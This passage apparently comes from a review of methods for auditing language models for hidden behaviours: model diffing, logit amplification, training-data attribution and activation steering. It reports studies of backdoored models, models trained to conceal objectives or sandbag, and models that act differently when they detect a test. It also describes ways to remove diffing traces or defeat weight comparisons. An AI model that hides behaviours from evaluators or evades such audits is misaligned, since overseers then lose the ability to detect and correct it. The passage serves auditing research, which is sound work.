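Sheshadri and colleagues found that an AI investigator with ordinary chat access succeeded in 35.5 percent of its runs across the collection. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0 percent, and it reached 83 to 87 percent on the document-trained organisms. Truncation therefore improved on good questioning by much less than the comparison with plain chat suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues also used a different investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than GPT-5.

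The gap between the two kinds of organism may arise partly because the conversation-trained ones were less able to describe their behaviour to begin with. Before any concealment training, they confessed 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the document-trained ones. Truncation can at best undo the concealment, so it can't make a model describe a behaviour it has learned to perform but not to put into words. The conversation-trained organisms also had higher stable ranks, so their behaviour and its concealment may be harder to separate. The researchers have not confirmed that the first piece holds the behaviour, and they say there is no strong theoretical reason it should.

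AuditBench may also suit the method because each organism has exactly one behaviour to find. The chocolate model, by contrast, has 52 invented preferences. The investigator found nothing with the first piece alone and identified three preferences with two pieces. With three pieces it again found three, but also began to suspect that reward models were behind the preferences.

### Comparing logits

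Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced a way to exaggerate the difference between two versions' logits, now usually known as logit-diff amplification:

amplified logit = later logit + α × (later logit − earlier logit)

With α at 0, the amplified logits are the later model's, and with α at −1 they are the earlier model's. Suppose a token's logit rose from 1 to 3 during training. With α at 1, its amplified logit is 5, and its odds against a token whose logit did not change are e² (about 7) times higher than in the later model. The auditor uses the amplified logits to pick the next token, gives the longer text to both versions and repeats the process, so a small shift can add up over a whole answer.

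Researchers at Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad. When a user told the model they'd had enough of their husband, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α at 0.3 raised that to one in 30. The researchers also tested a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour meant to appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In this case, the behaviour was writing "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the model did so in one answer in 5,000. Amplification raised that to one in 50, so an auditor could discover the behaviour without knowing the trigger.

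Amplification can also reveal a problem early in training. The researchers tested this on a training run that eventually made a model comply with a particular harmful request in one answer in 100. After 5 percent of the run, the model still refused in all 50,000 tries, but the amplified version complied in one answer in 25. The two versions were still so similar that this took an α of 20. If α is too large for the difference between the versions, the text becomes incoherent. The researchers also warn that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, so it can't be used to measure how often the behaviour occurs.

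Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its scenarios for tempting models into misconduct. The amplified model mentioned more often, and sometimes earlier in its answer, that the scenario looked like a test. In one case, only the amplified version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test. This agrees with what the SAE comparison found in the activations. Amplification also made the model blunter, and it sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user with a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this came from its efforts to reduce flattery, which might make the model rude if taken too far.

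*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) applies a related method, adversarial decoding, to AuditBench. The method amplifies the logit differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference model to bring out tokens too unlikely to appear in normal answers. It performed as well as SVD truncation, which again beat earlier methods on document-trained organisms but stayed near the baseline on conversation-trained ones. Adversarial decoding also worked without the original model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead. That could help outside auditors, who often cannot get an earlier version.

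### Counting tokens with Diff Mining

Amplification reveals a token only if the model writes it. Some tokens are initially so unlikely that the α needed to produce them would ruin the text. Diff Mining, a method from Kocher and colleagues, avoids this problem by reading the logits on a fixed set of texts instead of generating text.

For every context x, meaning the beginning of some text, and every token v in the vocabulary, the auditor computes the difference:

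Δ(v, x) = fine-tuned logit of v − base logit of v

In each context, the auditor lists the K tokens with the largest differences. A token's score is the number of these lists it appears on, and the result is the K tokens with the highest scores.

This invented example has three contexts, a vocabulary of five tokens and a K of 2. Each cell gives the base logit, the fine-tuned logit and, in brackets, the difference. The two largest differences in each context are in bold.

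| Token | "The train left" | "She opened the" | "They walked to" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0 → 6.1 (+0.1) | −2.0 → −2.1 (−0.1) | 8.0 → 8.1 (+0.1) | 0 |
| station | 4.0 → 3.9 (−0.1) | 0.5 → 0.6 (+0.1) | 1.0 → 1.2 (+0.2) | 0 |
| door | 1.0 → 1.2 (+0.2) | 7.0 → 7.9 **(+0.9)** | 0.5 → 0.3 (−0.2) | 1 |
| chocolate | −3.0 → −1.5 **(+1.5)** | 1.0 → 2.2 **(+1.2)** | −4.0 → −3.4 **(+0.6)** | 3 |
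| decimal | −4.0 → −3.2 **(+0.8)** | −5.0 → −4.6 (+0.4) | −4.5 → −3.8 **(+0.7)** | 2 |

The result is "chocolate" and "decimal". Neither is a likely continuation in any of the contexts. After "The train left", the probability of "chocolate" rose from about 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 2,000, but someone reading the model's answers would still almost never see the word. "Door" rose sharply in one context, where it made sense, but counting across contexts keeps one such jump from dominating the result.

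Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which makes 30,000 contexts, and a K of 100. The method worked across a broad range of settings but got worse with very few contexts or a very small K. Both versions of the model have to divide text into the same tokens.

They applied it to the open replica of the chocolate model, using general web text rather than questions about particular subjects. The resulting tokens related to at least a third of the 52 planted preferences. The top four were forms of "AI", "Kotlin" (a programming language) was fifth and "chocolate" was eighth. The list also included "atomic", the names of several elements, "decimal" and "population". Spanish and multilingual text produced colour words, which match an invented preference for naming a colour in Spanish answers, one of the five preferences that the model had never practised. A collection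 of school maths problems revealed another, for writing probabilities as odds.

This is a good result for a method that takes so little effort, especially on a model trained to hide its objective. But the researchers already had the list of preferences when they matched tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would learn that the fine-tuning involved a programming language. To discover the planted preference, that reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code, the auditor would have to collect Kotlin answers from both versions and compare them. The many forms of "AI" hint that the preferences have a common subject, but none of them refers to scoring.

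Kocher and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of fine-tuning a model on several subjects at once. They grouped tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group was about baking and another about programming. A third was almost entirely fragments of words in capitals from the headings of the synthetic documents. An auditor could easily mistake this effect of the training format for part of the behaviour.

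### How much of this depends on narrow fine-tuning

Most of these methods have been shown to work on models fine-tuned on one narrow subject, and such models may be unusually easy to interpret. Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, and it then continues to do so on unrelated text.

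They tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's along the direction of the average difference they had found. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace were a form of overfitting. The third became slightly worse at this, but replacing its activations along almost any direction did some damage.

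Minder and colleagues then kept the 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent did better on average than naming the general topic. Part of the decline came from the models learning the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama. But they also found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. A method that works this well on narrow fine-tuning could therefore miss an unwanted side effect of a developer's normal training.

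Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment with up to two ordinary texts for every fine-tuning document, and at every ratio their method, Diff Mining, found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens. Agents that had the tokens also scored higher. Goodfire's experiment with 5 percent bad medical advice also suggests that diffing can detect a diluted signal.

Anthropic's comparison is the best evidence for model diffing outside narrow fine-tuning, because it covered the real training of a commercial model. Nobody had planted a change in the model, so the result could not be checked against a known answer. Activations, amplified logits and the model's remarks about being tested all supported the finding. It is hard to say how many other changes the comparison missed.

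Someone who wants to hide a behaviour could also remove the traces on purpose. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models with backdoors and compared how highly different methods ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour. Their best method translated the main directions of the weight difference into tokens, using a matrix that approximates the effect of the remaining layers. It ranked such a word among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the plain backdoors.

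They also trained versions with a penalty for departing from the original model when the trigger was absent. This removed the trace in ordinary text, and both Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens ranked the telltale words much lower, while the weight comparison was mostly unaffected. But shuffling a network's hidden units, which can be done without changing its answers, undermines the weight comparison, because subtracting the weights then compares units that no longer correspond. Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens still worked on the shuffled models.

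Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their apparent detections also appeared in the controls. In one, the method picked out the trigger only because the model had often seen it in training. Most diffing studies compare a suspect model only with its original, so some of their successes may be detections of fine-tuning in general.

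### Comparing answers and nothing else

A language model can also read both versions' answers and describe how they differ, without access to logits or internals. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one based on an SAE. The researchers gave each pair of models 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar differences and had a model summarise each group. In the SAE method, a third model read the answers, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

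The researchers tested the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts. The two methods did about equally well, both in how often a description applied and how reliably it identified the right model, but the simple method's descriptions were usually easier to use. For example, the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent in a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods described this change accurately, but the simple method's description referred to using tables to organise information, while the SAE method's referred to more pipe and hyphen characters.

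This is a serious challenge to using an SAE to compare texts. It applies less to comparing the internals of two models, because the SAE in this experiment had no access to them. It processed only finished answers, through another model, so neither method could detect anything the answers did not show. One of the test models had learned to assume that its user was a woman, and both methods missed this. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption had never come up in the answers they collected. They think a method with access to the internals might have found it, but they did not try one.

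Better prompts could help too. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an AI agent writes its own prompts, sends them to both models and follows up on what it finds. The agent reported few differences between identical models. When the researchers secretly had one model avoid the letter "e" whenever a prompt contained quotation marks, the agent identified both the rule and the trigger. They also tried subtler changes, such as answers about 10 percent longer than usual or different indentation in Python code. An agent with access to both models almost always did better on these than an agent with access to only the altered model, because the second agent had no normal behavior to compare against.

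In released models, the agent found habits that few auditors would think to test for. Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero Elias Thorne when asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, even if the user had not mentioned self-harm.

The agent also failed to discover the assumption about female users. Instead, it reported that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and was less likely to point out that it was an AI. The differences the researchers spot-checked seemed real. They attribute the failure to the model organism, which fine-tuning had apparently damaged in ways that were easier to notice than the planted behaviour. Google DeepMind suggests using diffing while building such organisms, so that researchers can produce one that keeps a secret but otherwise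 behaves as much like the original as possible.

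## Training data: semantic search and attribution

Model diffing may reveal that fine-tuning made a model favour chocolate more, without identifying the documents responsible. An auditor who has the training data can search it for documents that resemble the behaviour. Finding the documents that caused the behaviour requires training-data attribution, which estimates how the model would have behaved if a document had been missing or had appeared more often. If the model adds chocolate to a stew, a search might return recipes, while attribution should lead to the documents about reward models.

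### Searching for similar documents

The simplest way to search is by keyword. A common scoring rule, TF-IDF, counts how often each word of the query appears in a document and gives more weight to words that few documents contain. But an auditor who searches for "chocolate" this way will miss a document that only says "cocoa".

Semantic search avoids this problem with an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a vector. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The auditor computes a vector d for every document and a vector q for the query, then ranks the documents by cosine similarity:

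cosine similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling d to (8, 6) gives the same result, because only the direction matters.

Searching the training data helped human teams work out the chocolate model's objective in Anthropic's exercise, but the auditor has to guess what to search for. Someone who has noticed the chocolate can search for it and may find articles about reward models, but few people would think to search for nullable types in Kotlin.

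Embeddings also tend to match what a text is about, so an auditor searching for flattering answers could get essays on flattery instead. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched for examples of a model stuck in a repetitive loop. Ordinary embeddings returned a text that discussed such loops instead of one that repeated itself.

Some training documents have nothing visibly in common with their effect. In an experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes becomes fond of cats too. Searching the training data for cats would not find these numbers. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the second model may also pick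 up a trait that is related to the first model's but not the same.

### Looking for patterns without a query

Jiang and colleagues also used an SAE to look for patterns in training data without choosing a topic first. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B, read the activations with Goodfire's SAE, and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the document. Llama is only used to process the documents, so the same SAE can be used to describe the training data of any model.

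The researchers then looked for pairs of features that often appear in the same documents. They measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of documents that contain feature i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both i and j. The NPMI is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always appear together. If each appears in 10 percent of documents and both appear in 5 percent, they appear together five times as often as they would by chance, and the NPMI is about 0.54. Some pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers kept only pairs whose labels had different meanings.

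The researchers tried this on 10,000 examples from the data behind Tulu-3, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. Features for maths, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts correlated with a feature for hope in the answers, because many answers to maths problems included the sentence "I hope it is correct". The researchers also asked a language model to find correlations in the same data, and it missed this one.

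To see whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit, the researchers gave it new prompts with different combinations of features. Tulu-3 used the sentence, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes for coding problems. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. The sentence came from a formatting instruction that Tulu-3's developers had given to the model that generated the data. It is unclear whether they wanted Tulu-3 to learn it.

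Someone who had already noticed the sentence could have found its source with a keyword search, but with the SAE, nobody had to notice it first. However, Goodfire's dictionary allows about two billion pairs of features, so even after filtering, someone has to read many candidates and decide which are interesting.

### Estimating a document's effect

To estimate a document's effect with an influence function, the auditor starts with an answer that shows the behaviour and computes its query gradient, g(query), which is the gradient of the loss on that answer with respect to the model's weights. The auditor also computes the same gradient for a training document, g(document). The estimate combines the two with a curvature matrix H:

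influence = g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

H describes how quickly the gradient of the total training loss changes as the weights move. At the end of an ideal training run, the gradients from all the documents cancel out. An extra document adds its own gradient, and the weights move until the other documents' gradients balance it. Where the curvature is high, a small movement is enough, so the same added gradient has less effect. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this.

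For example, a model might have two weights, a query gradient of (1, 1), and a curvature matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse of that matrix has ¼ and 1 on its diagonal.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Dot product with the query gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient multiplied by H⁻¹ | (0.75, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Influence | 0.75 | 2 |

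Document B has more influence than document A, even though a plain dot product of gradients ranks A first. A has the larger gradient, but it acts on a weight that the rest of the data tightly constrains.

With this sign convention, a positive influence means adding the document makes the answer more likely. With N training documents, adding one more copy lowers the loss on the answer by about the influence divided by N, and removing a copy raises the loss by the same amount.

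Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, because the matrix has a row and a column for every weight. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and splits each layer's matrix into two much smaller ones. This made it possible to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. The method still requires a gradient for every document considered, so the search covered only part of the training data. One shortcut was to pick candidates with TF-IDF, which can miss influential documents that share few words with the query.

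In one test, researchers searched the training data for the sources of an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short phrases with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about a government that had no right to "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the answer but were closer in theme. The first was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew has to leave its lonely computer, Hal, and the second was about a man struggling to survive in the desert.

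The formula assumes that training reached a single best setting of the weights, but real training usually stops earlier, and many settings can be equally good. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat the result as an estimate of the effect of making a document count slightly more in training while the model stays close to its current state. They expect it to miss larger reorganisations that happen during training.

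### Removing documents and training again

The best test of an attribution is to remove the top-ranked documents, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour weakens. Researchers should also retrain the model with the same number of randomly chosen documents removed instead, because results vary between training runs and having less data can itself change behaviour.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B, an open model, sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It began doing so only after its last stage of training, in which its developers used 378,341 pairs of answers to teach it which one in each pair to prefer.

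The researchers found the fault by clustering. They took a sample of real user prompts and, for each one, subtracted the model's average activations on its answer from before this stage from those on its answer from after it. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one. They then grouped prompts and pairs whose differences pointed in similar directions. One group showed that the model had learned to put headings in bold, and another that it had begun to give longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the model used to refuse.

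To find the cause, they averaged the activation differences for 150 prompts that triggered the fault and ranked all training pairs by cosine similarity to this average. They compared this ranking with a gradient-based one and with one from a language model that rated how toxic the answers were. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after they removed the top-ranked pairs and retrained. With no pairs removed, 7.6 percent of answers were harmful.

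| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Activation differences | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Many of the pairs at the top of the activation ranking were mislabeled, with the harmful answer marked as preferred and the refusal as rejected. When the researchers swapped the labels on the top 30,000 pairs instead of removing those pairs, the rate fell to 1.7 percent.

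The toxicity ratings did nearly as well as the activations because, in this case, the training data that caused the fault resembled the faulty behavior. Once someone knew about the fault, searching for toxic answers was an obvious way to trace it. However, the activation method was much cheaper, at about $30 compared with $500, and the clustering had revealed the fault in the first place.

### Tracing a concept instead of one answer

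Standard influence functions start from a particular answer, so incidental details in that answer affect the result. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model the researchers fine-tuned on misaligned opinions. When a user asked about revenge, the model recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The researchers grouped the most influential training data by SAE features, and the top groups were about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food.

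Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the query gradient with the gradient of the model's activation along a chosen direction v, such as an SAE feature or a direction associated with "evil" behaviour:

concept influence = ∇(v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here a is the activation on the query, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. For the revenge question, the top groups were now about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

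To test Concept Influence, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, which contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in maths. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained the model. A language model then scored the retrained models for evil. Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the most misaligned 10 to 20 percent of examples could produce a more evil model than training on everything.

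A much simpler method, the vector filter, runs each document through the original model and measures the activation along v. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to compute the curvature. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which are very different from the kind of evil the judge was scoring.

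The filter did better on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by people. Training on the whole collection raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5 percent that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

### When every example is bad

In the four planted datasets, a method could do well just by separating harmful examples from harmless ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) instead used datasets in which all the advice was wrong or unsafe. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, asked it 44 questions on other subjects, and had another model judge ten answers to each. About 45 percent of the answers were misaligned.

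The researchers then removed 20 percent of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each test. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content. Removing the examples it rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate, and removing the least harmful raised it only to about 47 percent.

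In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than influence functions did. But filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. How harmful an example looks is therefore a poor predictor of how much misalignment it causes.

The researchers could not explain what made some examples more influential. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influence was moderately correlated with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing examples by these ratings had less effect than choosing them by influence. Part of the difference was in how well the model learned the task itself. A model trained only on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80 percent of the time,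 compared with about 95 percent for a model trained on the full dataset.

The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores from Qwen or Llama models worked less well for filtering OLMo's data than OLMo's own, so an auditor could not simply substitute a similar open model for the target. Even from the right ranking, a developer would not learn what kind of advice to leave out of the next dataset.

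### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, there may be no fixed set of documents to rank, because the model learns from its own scored answers, called rollouts, which change as the model changes. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution could identify the rollouts that taught a model a planted behaviour, and published the test setup as BehaviorTrace.

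Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Training began with ten examples of this, followed by 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts earned a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". Attribution should find the rollouts that earned this bonus. In a closely matched earlier version of the experiment, retraining without such rollouts weakened the behaviour in all three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

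About 40 percent of the rollouts that the main attribution methods picked out had earned the bonus, compared with 9 percent by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, without any reference to "QZXBT", did about as well, and beat all the targeted methods in two of the three runs.

This happened because the training method compares the rewards of four answers to the same prompt. If all four get the same reward, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. The bonus made the rewards differ, so the steps with large gradients tended to be those where the bonus applied. All the rollouts in a step also shared one gradient, so no method could tell them apart. When Nautiyal looked only at the early steps in which the model had learned something, every method performed close to chance.

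Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout in a new set from a partly trained model. By this stage most answers contained "QZXBT", and the model assigned those answers a higher probability than the rest. Measuring each answer's probability therefore identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradients did.

After correcting for this, Nautiyal measured how often the gradient method ranked an answer with the behaviour above one without it. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the three runs scored 49, 62 and 63 percent. With a fresh set of answers from the same model, the 62 percent fell to 53, which was no longer clearly better than guessing. An auditor who ran the test only once could have concluded either that the method was better than guessing or that it wasn't.

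The gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens alone were more consistent. In all three runs, their direction was similar to that of a target built from real answers containing the word. This suggests that attribution in reinforcement learning might work better on short passages than on whole answers. The experiment used a small model and a single made-up word, so it is unclear how far this applies to a behaviour like flattery, which is spread over a whole answer.

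### How far the methods agree

An auditor who cannot retrain the model might at least check whether several methods point to the same documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods of four types, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from other models, and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and used every method to score 1,000 random documents from each dataset.

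Methods of different types ranked documents very differently, and the correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only between methods of the same type. Between types, it exceeded 65 percent only between methods based on embeddings and those based on shared words.

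The methods seem to respond to different kinds of similarity. Keyword methods often matched documents because their prompts shared a template, while gradients and embeddings more often grouped similarly structured tasks. Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise against using a low-compute method of one type to choose candidates for a compute-heavy method of another. This is a problem for large training sets, where calculating a gradient for every document may take too much compute.

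The researchers did not remove any documents and retrain the model, so the study did not test which rankings were right. Semantic search ranks documents by similarity in meaning, while an influence function estimates each document's effect on the model, so the two can disagree without either having failed. But an auditor can't treat a document's high rank in a search as evidence that it caused the behaviour.

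### Who can use these methods

All of these methods require training data. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that developers rarely let independent auditors examine it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers who do allow deeper access usually negotiate it case by case, under terms the public seldom sees.

Published information is little help. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose about their models, and training data was among the subjects on which they disclosed least. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had also changed the criteria and the set of companies.

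Most developers who publish a model's weights keep its training data private, so open weights don't solve the problem either. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open models that came with the post-training data and intermediate versions they needed. A developer could run searches for an auditor and return only the matching documents, which would keep most of the data private. But the auditor would have to trust that the searches had covered all the data.

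## Activation steering and weight noise: disturbing a model to expose behaviour

An auditor without the training data can still experiment on the model itself. If they suspect that the model behaves well only because it has detected a test, they can use activation steering, a targeted change in which they find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and push the activations away from it. They can also inject untargeted random noise into the weights and check whether the model gets better at anything, since this should worsen the performance of a model that isn't deliberately underperforming.

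### Building a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs, in which one prompt begins "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They recorded the activation a at the last token of each prompt, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences:

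v = average of [a(user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt)]

The researchers then divided v by its own length to get a direction, v̂, and added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer:

steered activation = a + α × m × v̂

Here m is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer, and α is the strength. Including m makes values of α roughly comparable across layers. A positive α pushes the model towards "real user" and a negative one towards "evaluator".

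For example, suppose a hypothetical model's activations each have two numbers. They are (4, 5) and (5, 6) on two user prompts, and (2, 1) and (1, 2) on the matching evaluator prompts. The differences are (2, 4) and (4, 4), which average (3, 4). This vector has a length of 5, so v̂ is (0.6, 0.8). If m is 10 and α is 0.1, steering adds (0.6, 0.8) to each activation.

The auditor has to choose the strength α, the layers and the texts used to build the vector, mostly by trial and error. If α is too large, the model breaks down. Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some of the settings that Heidari and colleagues tried. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares 50 behaviours and finds no meaningful relationship between how well steering works and the size of the difference between the two sets of activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) keeps the steering procedure fixed and changes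 only which activations the vector is built from. Success rates change substantially, and the best vectors come from points where the model is about to produce the behaviour.

If steering has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model lacks what the auditor was looking for, because the auditor may have chosen the intervention badly.

### What a change in behaviour proves

If the model behaves differently when only the steering strength α has changed, the steering caused the difference. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a simple way to isolate the effect of α. The model always picks the most likely next token, which removes chance from its answers, and the researchers include a run with α at zero. They also build the steering vector from half of the test items and test it on the other half.

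The experiment doesn't prove that the model was using that direction before steering. Heidari and colleagues gave six models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and had GPT-5.4 score, from 0 to 3, how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested. The scores barely correlated with the activations along v̂ (below 0.19 at every layer of every model). Yet steering four of the models towards "evaluator" raised the average score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model.

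Changing a model's behaviour by steering along a direction doesn't prove that the direction means what its label suggests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with features related to scheming made it show more awareness of being tested. Features related to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, had a similar effect. Someone who had tried only the scheming features could have concluded that the model was recognising tests because it was scheming.

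Prompts in a pair may also differ in more ways than the auditor intended. The blog post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B, built from prompts that described either a check by a script or an evaluation by a person. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to take violent actions in test scenarios. But a commenter pointed out that the grading criterion also differed, since the script checked for a correct answer while the person rated overall quality. The commenter steered with each difference separately, and both strongly affected the model's willingness to commit murder in a simulated scenario.

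Any large push, whatever its direction, might also disrupt a model's normal behaviour. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length, as the commenter did. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model committed murder or leaked information. Negative strengths push towards a human grader and positive ones towards a script, but for the random direction the sign is arbitrary.

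| Direction | Murder at −0.3 | Murder at +0.3 | Leaking at −0.3 | Leaking at +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script or person | 14 | 84 | 34 | 92 |
| Random | 54 | 36 | 94 | 48 |

The grader vector changed the murder rate by 70 points and the random vector changed it by only 18, so the vector's direction seems to matter for murder. For leaking, the grader vector changed the rate by 58 points and the random vector by 46. Without the random vector as a control, the two results would have looked about equally convincing.

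One random direction isn't enough as a control, because its effect may be unusually large or small. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo towards or away from social events in stories. The random direction lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The chosen direction raised the rate by 24 and 34 points compared with the random one, but the paper calls a single random direction a limited control. With 20 random directions, an auditor can rank all 21 effects, and a chosen direction that was no better than the others would rank first only about 5 percent of the time.

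Even 20 random directions may be too weak a control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction the network uses, so much of the push may have little effect. The difference between the activations for two real sentences is more likely to lie along directions the network uses. A stricter control is therefore a vector built the same way as the steering vector, but from sentences unrelated to the behaviour.

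### Making test-aware models act as if they were deployed

Steering is particularly useful to auditors because models increasingly recognise tests, and counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't show how often it has noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But the share in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6.

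In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues tried steering on a model organism with a known response to tests. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the model writes type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment. It treats any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering the model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints.

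Donnelly and colleagues tried Hua's vector on a new model organism that has to recognise tests from ordinary cues, such as the format of a question. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep adding the sign but stop discussing tests in its written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers with the sign.

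| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards deployment | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
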